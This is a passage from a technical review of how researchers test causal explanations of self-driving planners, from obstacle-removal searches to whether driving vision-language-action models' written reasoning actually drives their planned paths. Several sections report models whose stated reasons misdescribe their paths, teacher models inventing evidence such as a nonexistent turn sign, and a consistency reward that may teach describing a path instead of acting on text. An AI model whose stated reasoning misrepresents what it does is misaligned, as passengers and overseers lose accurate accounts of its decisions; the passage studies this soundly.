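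Applying the definition therefore requires a record of what happened between the scene and the outcome. Elimelech and colleagues use a simpler model that contains only the obstacles and the outcome, because adding the order of events would make the search take much more computation. To compensate, they leave out obstacles that the car never observed and treat crashes into different obstacles as different outcomes. In the example above, stopping behind A and stopping behind B would then be different outcomes, so removing A would reveal its effect. Separating outcomes this way doesn't help when both causes lead to the same one, as when a planner brakes for a cyclist just before a backup brake like the one on Motional's car would have done so.

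### Removing sets, and keeping only a few objects

A tester can look for redundant causes in two ways. The first is to start with the full scene and look for a minimal set of objects whose removal changes the outcome, which Yaacov and colleagues call a necessary explanation. The second is to start with an empty road and look for a minimal set of objects that restores the outcome when added, which they call a sufficient explanation.

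In one of their simulated crashes, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two can't cause it by themselves. Obstacles 1 and 3 play the same role as the two parked vehicles. An engineer can reproduce the fault by keeping either trio, or avoid it by moving 1 and 3.

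The difficulty is the number of runs. A scene with n objects has 2ⁿ subsets, and in principle each needs its own run, so 10 objects need 1,024 runs, 15 need 32,768 and 20 need more than a million. The street scenes that Panda and colleagues edited one object at a time had about 15 objects on average. Testing every pair in a scene of that size would take only 105 more runs and would detect the parked vehicles, but not three overlapping causes. A planner that samples its paths at random needs several runs per subset.

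Yaacov and colleagues tried to shorten the search for necessary sets. They collected 1,500 crashes by neural-network drivers on 15 kinds of track in two simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They didn't allow the search to remove the obstacle that the car hit, since that answer is always available and explains little. Their baseline tries small sets first and stops at the first one whose removal changes the outcome. Their method makes 50 random removals, uses the results to estimate each obstacle's responsibility, and removes obstacles in that order until the outcome changes. It then puts back any obstacles that didn't need to be removed.

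The baseline took 159 to 3,169 runs, depending on the track and the number of obstacles, and the guided search took 52 to 2,305. The guided search needed fewer runs in all 75 comparisons, but sometimes by a small margin. On MetaDrive's curved road with 19 obstacles, it took 324 runs and the baseline took 340.

The sets also helped find a nearby safe scene. The researchers shifted only the obstacles in a necessary set and compared this with random shifts and with DeCaF, a method that uses earlier passes and failures to learn where to search. With 100 runs on MetaDrive's straight road with 19 obstacles, their method succeeded in 70 percent of cases, random search in 30 percent and DeCaF in 25 percent.

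The formal definition of "necessary" is narrow. A removal counts if the car no longer crashes into the same obstacle, even if it hits another one instead. Sufficiency tests have a different weakness, because they leave the road nearly empty, and the forecasting models that Roelofs and colleagues tested seemed to respond to the emptiness itself.

### Removing training experiences

The same approach works on a planner's training data. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained an agent to drive in the CARLA simulator, then deleted sets of bad experiences from its training log, such as collisions, leaving the road or touching the lane edge. The agent is a table rather than a neural network. For each combination of seven rounded measurements, such as speed and distance to an object, the table stores a value for each of nine steering and pedal actions, and the agent takes the action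 with the highest value. Because the agent is this simple, they can replay the log without the deleted experiences and calculate exactly what the table would have contained.

On the full driving task, the trained agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. It reached the goal from none when the researchers deleted the bad experiences, or when they kept those experiences but cancelled their penalties. But bad experiences made up 75,614 of the 344,627 updates in that part of the log, and the researchers did not try deleting the same number of ordinary updates. Part of the damage may therefore come simply from changing so much of the log.

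They then looked at single decisions, asking why the agent chose one action rather than another, the foil. They took the foil from an edited agent that was about to fail, and searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the trained agent's choice if they were removed or their penalties cancelled. In one case, the agent preferred braking and steering left to accelerating straight ahead by 6.14 points. Deleting a single road departure, from training episode 435, reversed the preference to −1.49. Keeping that event but cancelling its penalty left a preference of only 0.48 for braking, so the penalty accounted for most of the effect.

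Irfan and colleagues tested such explanations in three ways, the first two on 47 decisions:

- Foil reproduction checks whether the edited agent picks the foil and not some third action. It did in 46 of the 47 cases. One bad experience was enough in 25 cases. In the rest, the smallest group that worked was larger, though the search tried only certain groupings and may have missed single experiences.
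- Specificity checks whether deleting other experiences would have worked as well. Deleting equally many random bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the choice. That is unsurprising for a table, in which most entries have little to do with one another. Deleting ordinary experiences of the foil action in the same situation was a harder control, and it changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed.
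- Behavioural relevance checks whether the decision matters to the drive. In nine separate cases, from other starting positions, a failing agent drove up to the decision and the trained agent then took over. It reached the goal in three of them, and in none without the explaining experiences. In the other six cases it took over at most four steps before the car left the road, too late to recover.

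Many of the agent's choices were also close to ties. On the full task, its two best actions differed by a median of 0.009 points, while reaching the goal earned 50. A very small edit can reverse a choice that close, so the size of an explaining group is weak evidence of how important its experiences were.

### Searching for the smallest change

A tester can also have a program search for the smallest edit of any kind that flips a decision. With the two parked vehicles, that edit would have to change both, since no change to only one of them is enough.

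An early version for street scenes came from Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*. They used an image generator that builds each scene from 40 adjustable blobs, which roughly correspond to objects. Each blob k has numbers φₖ for its position and shape and ψₖ for its appearance. The search starts from the original values, marked q, and minimises

decision loss + λ Σₖ (|φₖ − φₖ^q| + |ψₖ − ψₖ^q|)

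The decision loss falls as the network moves towards the opposite answer, and the sum of absolute differences penalises changes to the scene. This sum favours edits to a few blobs over small edits to all of them. The network under test judged from one image whether the car could go forward, stop, turn left or turn right, so it wasn't a full planner. For one image, the search found that the network would have answered "stop" if the car in front had been closer and its brake lights clearer.

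Zemni and colleagues then deliberately trained a faulty network, whose "turn right" answer also depended on cars on the left. They showed 20 people the network's decisions alongside OCTET's edited images, and showed a control group of 20 the decisions alone. When describing the network, 65 percent of the first group mentioned the left side, compared with nobody in the control group. The first group also correctly predicted 70 percent of the network's answers on new images, compared with 52.5 percent for the control group. The edited images helped people find a real cause, though about a third of those who saw them still missed it. Because the control group received no explanation, the study can't show whether edited images work better than other kinds of explanation.

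*DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to LC-LLM, a language model that receives a written description of a motorway scene and outputs a lane choice and a path. Even with only three allowed values for each editable piece of text, an average scene has 2.7 × 10¹¹ combinations, which is too many to try. DRIV-EX instead uses gradients, which measure how the decision responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. The gradients indicate how to change the description, and a second language model rewrites it under their influence so that it remains valid.

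The researchers chose scenes where the recorded driver's path would lead to a collision within four seconds if speeds stayed constant, but the planner made a safer choice. They searched for edits that would make the planner choose the driver's manoeuvre. An edit counted as a success if it flipped the decision, kept to the template and stayed very similar to the original text.

| Language model in the planner | Scenes | DRIV-EX | Best rival method | DRIV-EX after undoing needless edits |
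|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 75 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 65.3% |
| Mistral | 49 | 69.4% | 57.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90 | 34.4% | 30.0% | 55.6% |

The last column comes from an optional step that restores the original text piece by piece and keeps the best version. This step's large effect on Qwen2.5 means the first search often returned more changes than necessary. DRIV-EX can't insert or delete text, so it can change a parked vehicle's distance but can't remove the vehicle.

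Cardiel and colleagues also planted faults. They trained one planner on data in which cars always moved left and trucks always moved right when changing lanes. In 19 successful edits, DRIV-EX changed the vehicle type 89.5 percent of the time and other items 8.0 percent. A subtler fault tied the decision to the last digit of other vehicles' speeds. DRIV-EX changed those digits 52.9 percent of the time and other positions 5.3 percent.

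### When the smallest change isn't the reason

Suppose a planner gives stopping a score of 10 if vehicle A or B is near, minus 2g, where g measures glare from the sun. Driving on always scores 7. With both vehicles near and g at 1.4, stopping scores 7.2 and the car stops. Raising g to 1.6 lowers that score to 6.8, and the car drives on. This change is much smaller than removing both vehicles, so a search for the smallest change that reverses the decision would return glare. But the car stopped because the vehicles were near, even though glare lowered the score for stopping.

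Halpern's definition doesn't exclude glare, because it requires only that some other value would have changed the outcome. A sufficiency test does distinguish glare from the vehicles. With the vehicles present and no glare, stopping scores 10 and the car still stops, but it never stops for glare without vehicles.

A simulated crash from Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues has a similar structure. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1. But obstacles 7, 8 and 9 reproduce it on an otherwise empty track. Removing only obstacle 0 leaves those three in place and still prevents the crash, presumably because the remaining obstacles lead the car along a different path. Someone who stopped testing after finding one obstacle whose removal prevented the crash could have blamed obstacle 0.

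To address this, the researchers score each obstacle by 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest rearrangement involving it that avoids the crash. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 then score 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66, and obstacles 0 and 5 score 0.36 and 0.38. Here the obstacles that suffice get the higher scores. In the glare example, the size of the change is misleading, and the result also depends on how the tester compares a unit of glare with a metre of distance. Measuring the size of a change is also a problem in text, where changing a speed from 98.21 km/h to either 93.21 or 28.21 km/h alters one character.

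These doubts affect the main fault that Cardiel and colleagues report in an unmodified planner. They examined 33 edits that turned "keep lane" into a right lane change with a projected collision. More than half changed the car's own sideways speed from a value between −0.43 and 0 km/h to one between −4.0 and −0.47 km/h, where negative values mean moving right. They conclude that the planner has learned to associate sideways speed with lane changes at the expense of safety.

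The edits are good evidence that sideways speed can trigger a lane change, but they don't establish why the planner originally kept its lane. It might have done so because of a truck on the right. The edited scenes may also be inconsistent, because the search doesn't change the list of the car's recent positions. A car moving sideways at 4 km/h would have drifted more than two metres in the two seconds the list covers, but the list may show it going straight.

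Cardiel and colleagues also retrained the planner without sideways speed and acceleration. Projected collisions fell only from 753 to 736 in about 24,000 scenes, though they should have fallen sharply if that shortcut had caused many of the planner's dangerous choices. Removing all speeds and accelerations reduced projected collisions to 631, but nearly doubled the planner's error in predicting how far along the road the car would travel.

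## Written reasoning as an explanation of the planned path

A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) writes a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck" and then produces a path. Nobody has to choose a list of concepts in advance, and a passenger can read the sentence directly. Because the sentence comes first, readers may assume it causes the path. Researchers test this assumption by editing the sentence, or by removing the object it names, and measuring how far the path moves.

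### How the text reaches the path

Manalu and colleagues tested four models whose text can influence the path in different ways. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and its path as one long sequence, so the words are part of the input to every step of the path. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, both from NVIDIA, each write a single sentence. A separate diffusion network then generates the path using the language model's internal states for both the images and the sentence. ORION answers questions about the scene, the objects in it and the right decision, then condenses its internal state into one planning vector, which its planner receives instead of the words.

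In some other models, the text is a parallel readout that does not affect the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs that produce both from shared visual features, and notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Manalu's team left out one such model, OmniDrive, because editing its text could not change its path.

Even when the planner takes the text as an input, the text may have no effect on the path, because the planner also uses the images directly. The model first draws a text c from p(c | x), where x is the camera images, the car's recent motion and the driving instruction, and then draws a path a from p(a | c, x). Since the path depends on x as well as c, training can give c a large weight or none. CW-Net's scorer has no such second route. When a driving VLA writes "stop for the red light" and plans to stop, the red light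 in the image could have produced both the sentence and the plan.

### Five edits and a paraphrase

Manalu and colleagues kept all the other inputs fixed, replaced the model's own text and let the model produce its path again. They used five edits:

- delete: remove the text
- filler: put in meaningless tokens of the same length
- mistake: have a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"
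- negate: deny the decision with a fixed template, such as "there is no need to stop"
- swap: insert the decision sentence from another scene

A network may react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ = D(a_edit, a_own) − D(a_paraphrase, a_own)

Here a_own is the path that follows the model's own text, and D is the average trajectory shift. If a mistaken sentence moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is the difference, 0.6 metres. All experiments were repeated with three random seeds.

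To judge whether such an effect is large, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's path moved. The table gives average shifts in metres on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
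| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Among edits that changed only the text's meaning, the mistake edit on Alpamayo-1.5 had the largest effect, at 19.46 percent of the camera effect. Deleting AutoVLA's text on PhysicalAI-AV moved its path by about 26 percent of the camera effect. The paths of AutoVLA and ORION depend more on whether the slot contains ordinary text than on the text's meaning.

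Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence changed the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, but each edit that changed the meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. The images probably lead to the same decision as the sentence, so the path stays nearly the same without it. A test that only deleted text would have wrongly suggested that the model's reasoning does not affect its path.

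Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and behaviour are weakly coupled, but they measure the effect of editing the reasoning against the effect of blanking the cameras, which may make the coupling look weaker than it is. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the lanes and all the traffic, while changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path sideways by only a metre or two. The mistake edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint 2.09 metres further than a paraphrase did, which may be the full change that many of the new sentences described. A fairer scale would be the usual distance between the paths the model plans when it writes each sentence itself.

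The subtraction can also underestimate the effect of meaning. If a paraphrase moves the path 0.3 metres to the left and a mistaken sentence moves it 0.3 metres to the right, Δ is zero even though the two paths are 0.6 metres apart. By the triangle inequality, Δ cannot exceed the distance between the edited path and the paraphrased one, so the figures in the table are lower bounds on the effect of meaning.

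### Shuffled words and a repeated one

A trajectory shift alone doesn't show whether the path changed to match the new text. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked this in *VLADriveBench* by inserting text into ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator. On an empty road, a sentence about a pedestrian shortened the distance that Alpamayo-1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the simulated car followed its plans, the stopped-car sentence left it 20.1 metres behind its position in the normal run after 5.9 seconds.

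ORION also reacted to text, but not to its meaning. The researchers inserted a text that ORION had written while braking at every step of a normal run. This shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts", which occurred in all of ORION's texts on that route, shortened it by 0.846 metres. Among the texts the researchers wrote themselves, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

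Without these edits, ORION would have seemed the most faithful of the three models, because its text and actions agreed most often. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, for instance, its actions matched 96.5 percent of the texts that called for acceleration.

The size of the effect in Alpamayo-1.5 is less certain. Its makers trained it on real camera images, but Nguyen's team tested it on simulated ones. They treat their measured effects as upper limits because the text probably has more influence when the images are unfamiliar. They also found that the text has less influence when conspicuous objects are in view. The text seems to have some influence outside the simulator too, since Manalu and colleagues found effects of half a metre with real recordings in the model's native format.

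Manalu's and Nguyen's teams both found that the meaning of the reasoning has less effect in Alpamayo-R1, and Nguyen's team attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that the later model received. Manalu's team say the two models differ only in this training, but Nguyen's team say the later model also has a stronger language model and more training data. If so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

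### Removing the object that the reason names

If a model writes that it is moving right because of a stopped truck, a tester can erase the truck from the camera images and have the model write its reasoning and plan again. Manalu and colleagues did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. They used a separate list for each model because the models name different objects in the same scene. Software located each object and tracked it through every frame and camera where it was visible, and people corrected the outlines.

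They first compared three removal tools. Five people rated edited images from 1 to 5, initially without the original beside them.

| What the raters judged | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, edited image alone | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Removal of the object and quality of the new background | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Removal of shadows, reflections and glare | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
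| Preservation of the rest of the image | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |

ObjectClear did best partly because it can edit beyond the outline it is given. If an edit removes a car but leaves the red glare of its tail lights on the road, a model could correctly infer that a car is braking ahead. It would keep naming the car and slowing down for it, and a tester would wrongly conclude that its reasoning ignores the images.

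The models passed the first half of the test because they never wrote as if the removed object were still present. However, the new paths did not always match the new decisions. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

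Manalu and colleagues give examples of this failure but no rate, so it is hard to tell how common it is. The truck example also does not show why the path stayed the same. The truck may never have influenced the path, or another object or the car's recent motion may have been enough to keep it unchanged. Either way, the new sentence misdescribes the new path.

### Left in words, right on the road

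Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited texts with the paths that followed them. For every scene in which a model's text described a move to the left or right, they checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Distance between the median endpoints of "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
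| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. AutoVLA did very well, although edits that changed the meaning of the text affected its path less than they affected Alpamayo-1.5's. AutoVLA may have done well because it also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it, and they will agree even if neither influences the other. The separation of 7 metres suggests that many of AutoVLA's statements were about turns. Alpamayo's example sentences are about nudges around obstacles, which are much smaller movements.

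When the road bends, a test based on the path's endpoint can miss a nudge. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because of a trash bin. Its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line along the car's initial heading, so the endpoint test would count a contradiction. But the lane bent to the right, and within it the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which is the nudge the written reasoning described.

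Even a bend that a driver would hardly notice can move a car sideways by more than the 1.5-metre nudge around the trash bin. A car that follows a lane with a radius of 1,000 metres for 6.4 seconds at 10 metres per second travels 64 metres and ends up about 2 metres to one side of its original heading.

Yu and colleagues measured how much lane information affects a language model's judgment of whether a path matches its text. They used 100 texts from Alpamayo-1.5 that people had judged accurate, safe and coherent. People found that 74 of the paths matched their texts. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected 15 of those 74 when it received only the path's coordinates, and 4 when it also received the path's position relative to the lane.

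Curves don't fully explain Manalu's result, though. If every "left" path moved a metre to the left within its lane, every "right" path moved a metre to the right, and bends were unrelated to either, the two medians should still be roughly 2 metres apart. Bends would spread the endpoints out but wouldn't remove this difference. A second problem with endpoints may explain the rest. A car that nudges around a parked truck usually returns to the middle of its lane, and it may already be back there after 6.4 seconds. The largest sideways movement relative to the lane would be a better measure than the endpoint.

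Some of the remaining disagreement is probably real. In Yu's sample, people who knew the shape of the road still judged that 26 of the 100 paths did not match their texts. That sample covers speed decisions as well as sideways ones, so someone would still have to repeat the direction test in lane coordinates.

### Faithfulness defined by an intervention

Foutter and colleagues give a formal definition of what an edit should do if a driving model's reasoning is faithful. Their model receives an observation o and writes three steps: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision (z₃) such as "keep lane". It then produces a path a. The reasoning is "mechanistically faithful" if, for any step k and any replacement z′,

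p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, earlier steps) = E[p(a | z₃)]

where the average E runs over the later steps that the model would write after z′. The observation o appears on the left but not on the right. Once someone has overwritten a step, the original scene may no longer influence the path, except through steps that follow from the replacement. If a tester changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the path has to turn right even when the camera shows a straight road.

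No driving VLA described here comes close to this standard, and it isn't obvious that one should. If a fault or an attacker changed the text to "the road is clear", a perfectly faithful model would drive into a pedestrian standing in front of its cameras. If the images also influence the planned path directly, the explanation is less faithful, but the car might still avoid the collision.

The definition is also impractical to train on, because checking it requires many edits. Foutter and colleagues therefore train for consistency. They check five pairs for agreement: scene and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. A trace scores 1 if all five pairs agree and 0 otherwise.

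A faithful model provably always scores 1 if the judge of agreement is perfect. In a faithful model, each step comes only from the step before it, so neighbouring steps agree. The justification can affect the path only through the decision, so the justification and the path also agree, and all five checks pass.

This proof assumes that the model uses words in their ordinary sense, which the definition doesn't require. Suppose a model always turned right after writing "turn left". Its reasoning would be mechanistically faithful, because overwriting its decision would change the path exactly as the formula requires, but a judge would find the decision and the path inconsistent every time. ORION braked in response to an instruction to accelerate, so odd links between words and actions do occur. Passengers read the words in their ordinary sense, so both faithfulness and consistency matter to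 them.

Even with this assumption, a perfect score does not guarantee faithfulness, because a model that writes matching text separately from its path also scores 1.

### A critic called Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues trained a smaller vision-language model, Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs. Its training labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the pair. On 250 examples outside its training data, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which counts consistent and inconsistent examples equally, was 0.87 overall, ranging from 0.78 for description and justification to 0.94 for justification and decision.

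They then used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. The table compares this reward with other training rewards on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany.

| Training reward | Traces judged consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Agreement with an expert's reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

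Pinocchio made the traces more consistent but slightly increased the path error. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training examples and graded the final traces, so part of the gain may come from learning which traces Gemini grades as consistent. More importantly, a model can get a high reward either by acting on its text or by learning to describe its path well. Editing the text and checking whether the path changes would help separate these cases, but the consistency scores don't involve such edits.

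A further test came closer to an intervention. The team used Gemini to edit a hazard into each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire, a falling cyclist or a vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road. Gemini then judged whether the text and the path each responded to the hazard, and whether they were consistent with each other.

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, and aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
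| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained on path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues report that their model is 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo-1.5, based on rates of 7.6 and 4.6 percent across 66 scenes. Those rates amount to five scenes and three, and a difference of two scenes could easily be chance.

In the separate columns, the Pinocchio model's path responded in 21 scenes and its text in 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded to a hazard that the text did not properly take into account. If text and path responded independently, both would respond in about four scenes, close to the five that Gemini counted. Even after training for consistency, text and path seem to have reacted to new hazards largely independently.

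### Reasoning as a by-product

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) go further in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, proposing that planning in these models relies on data about the car's own motion and that the written reasoning is a by-product with no causal role. They trained versions of one vision-language model on about 50,000 nuPlan examples, leaving out different inputs, and scored the resulting three-second plans out of 100. "Motion data" in the table includes the car's current state, its recent positions and its navigation goal.

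| What the model had in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, images and motion data | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and motion data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Written reasoning and images | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model that wrote its reasoning did no better than the one that didn't, so a model can plan well on this benchmark without written reasoning. Manalu and colleagues object that this doesn't show that the first model ignores what it writes. The two models were trained separately and could have reached the same score in different ways, the first by using its written reasoning and the second by planning without any.

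The benchmark also left little room for reasoning to help. A model without camera input scored as well as the others, so most of these plans required little more than continuing the car's current motion. Since images didn't improve the score, it is a poor test of whether a sentence about the images matters.

Although Manalu and colleagues write otherwise, Song and colleagues also edited the text of a trained model. They replaced the decision at the end of the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. This is better evidence, but they report the score and not the trajectory shift, so the paths may have moved in ways the score doesn't capture.

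Their most convincing test changed the motion data and left the images alone. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent positions, so that a car which had been drifting left seemed to have been drifting right. The planned manoeuvre changed sides, but in every case they inspected, the text still argued correctly for the original direction. The car's history therefore affected the path without going through the text, and in these cases it overrode the text completely.

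The researchers also measured attention, which is how heavily the network weights each earlier part of its input. In the final layer, 27 percent of the path's attention went to the motion data, 19 percent to the reasoning and under 2 percent to the images. These figures fit their hypothesis only loosely, because 19 percent is a substantial share and attention to a word doesn't show that the word changes the output.

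### Reasons written with hindsight

Training data may teach models to write reasons that have little to do with how they decide. Recordings of human driving contain no written reasons, so developers have a large "teacher" model write them. Song's team, for instance, gave GPT-4.1 the scene and the path the human driver then took, and asked it to explain that path.

In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing the future path affects a teacher model's explanations. They chose 100 scenes in which the driver braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. For each scene, the teacher wrote two explanations from the same images and instructions, but one prompt also included ten points of the future path. Two people then rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

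| | Future path hidden | Future path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with a severe invention | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Preferred in direct comparison | 60.5% | 24.0% |

The raters called the remaining 15.5 percent of comparisons ties. In one example, the teacher that was given the path justified it with a mandatory-turn sign that wasn't there. A teacher told that the car turned right only has to find a reason for the turn, and it may invent one if the image shows none. The rates are probably lower in everyday driving, because the team chose hard scenes.

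Huang and colleagues call their rating "causal faithfulness", but it measures whether an explanation is specific, coherent and consistent with the scene. The teacher was explaining a human's driving, not a decision of its own, so its text could not be faithful in the sense used for planners. The finding still matters for planners because a student model learns from such texts. If half of its examples contain invented evidence, the student can't predict from the images when to write that evidence, but it may be able to predict this from the path it is about to plan. Training would then reward it for choosing the path first and a reason that fits it afterwards. Nobody has yet tested this directly by training a planner on each of the two sets of explanations and comparing how their paths respond to edited text.

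### Better driving without faithful reasons

Developers have a good reason to keep written reasoning even if it isn't faithful, because it can improve the model's decisions. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning with this benefit "functional" and treat this property as separate from faithfulness. A model that has to write "the light is red" in training must learn to represent the colour of the light, and its planned path can then depend on that representation without depending on the sentence. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that a faster model may keep the gains from training on reasoning even if its reasoning doesn't stay faithful.

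Writing can also help when a model is making its decision. Huang and colleagues asked a general vision-language model to pick the human driver's path from six candidates. It was right 28.1 percent of the time when it had the candidates from the start, and 56.6 percent when it first had to write down a decision based on the scene alone. The gain came from changing the order of the task, with no extra training, but it gives little evidence about whether the written reasons for the decision are the real ones.

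A model's driving can also improve without its written reasoning improving. Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no correlation across models between how accurately a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurate its paths were. When the prompt described a change to the scene, most models either overreacted or kept the path they had planned for the original scene.

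Unfaithful text may still be useful as a warning when it contradicts the planned path. In Yu's sample of 100 reliable texts, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted their text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The warning doesn't depend on the text causing the path. If a model describes one manoeuvre and plans another, at least one of the two is wrong, and a monitor can respond to the mismatch without identifying which.

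Foutter and colleagues suspect that a model might handle rare events better if it acted on sound reasoning about them, which is the argument for coupling the path more closely to the text. Their evidence is the difference between five scenes and three. Closer coupling also carries a risk, because the text is often wrong and a planner that followed it exactly would carry out any unsafe manoeuvre it prescribed. In the full set from which Yu's reliable texts came, 50 of 150 texts were unreliable, mostly because they described things that weren't in the scene, and 7 prescribed an unsafe manoeuvre.

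Nguyen simulated Alpamayo-1.5 driving on a suburban road without traffic. The model wrote about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, got stuck, and failed to finish the route in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.
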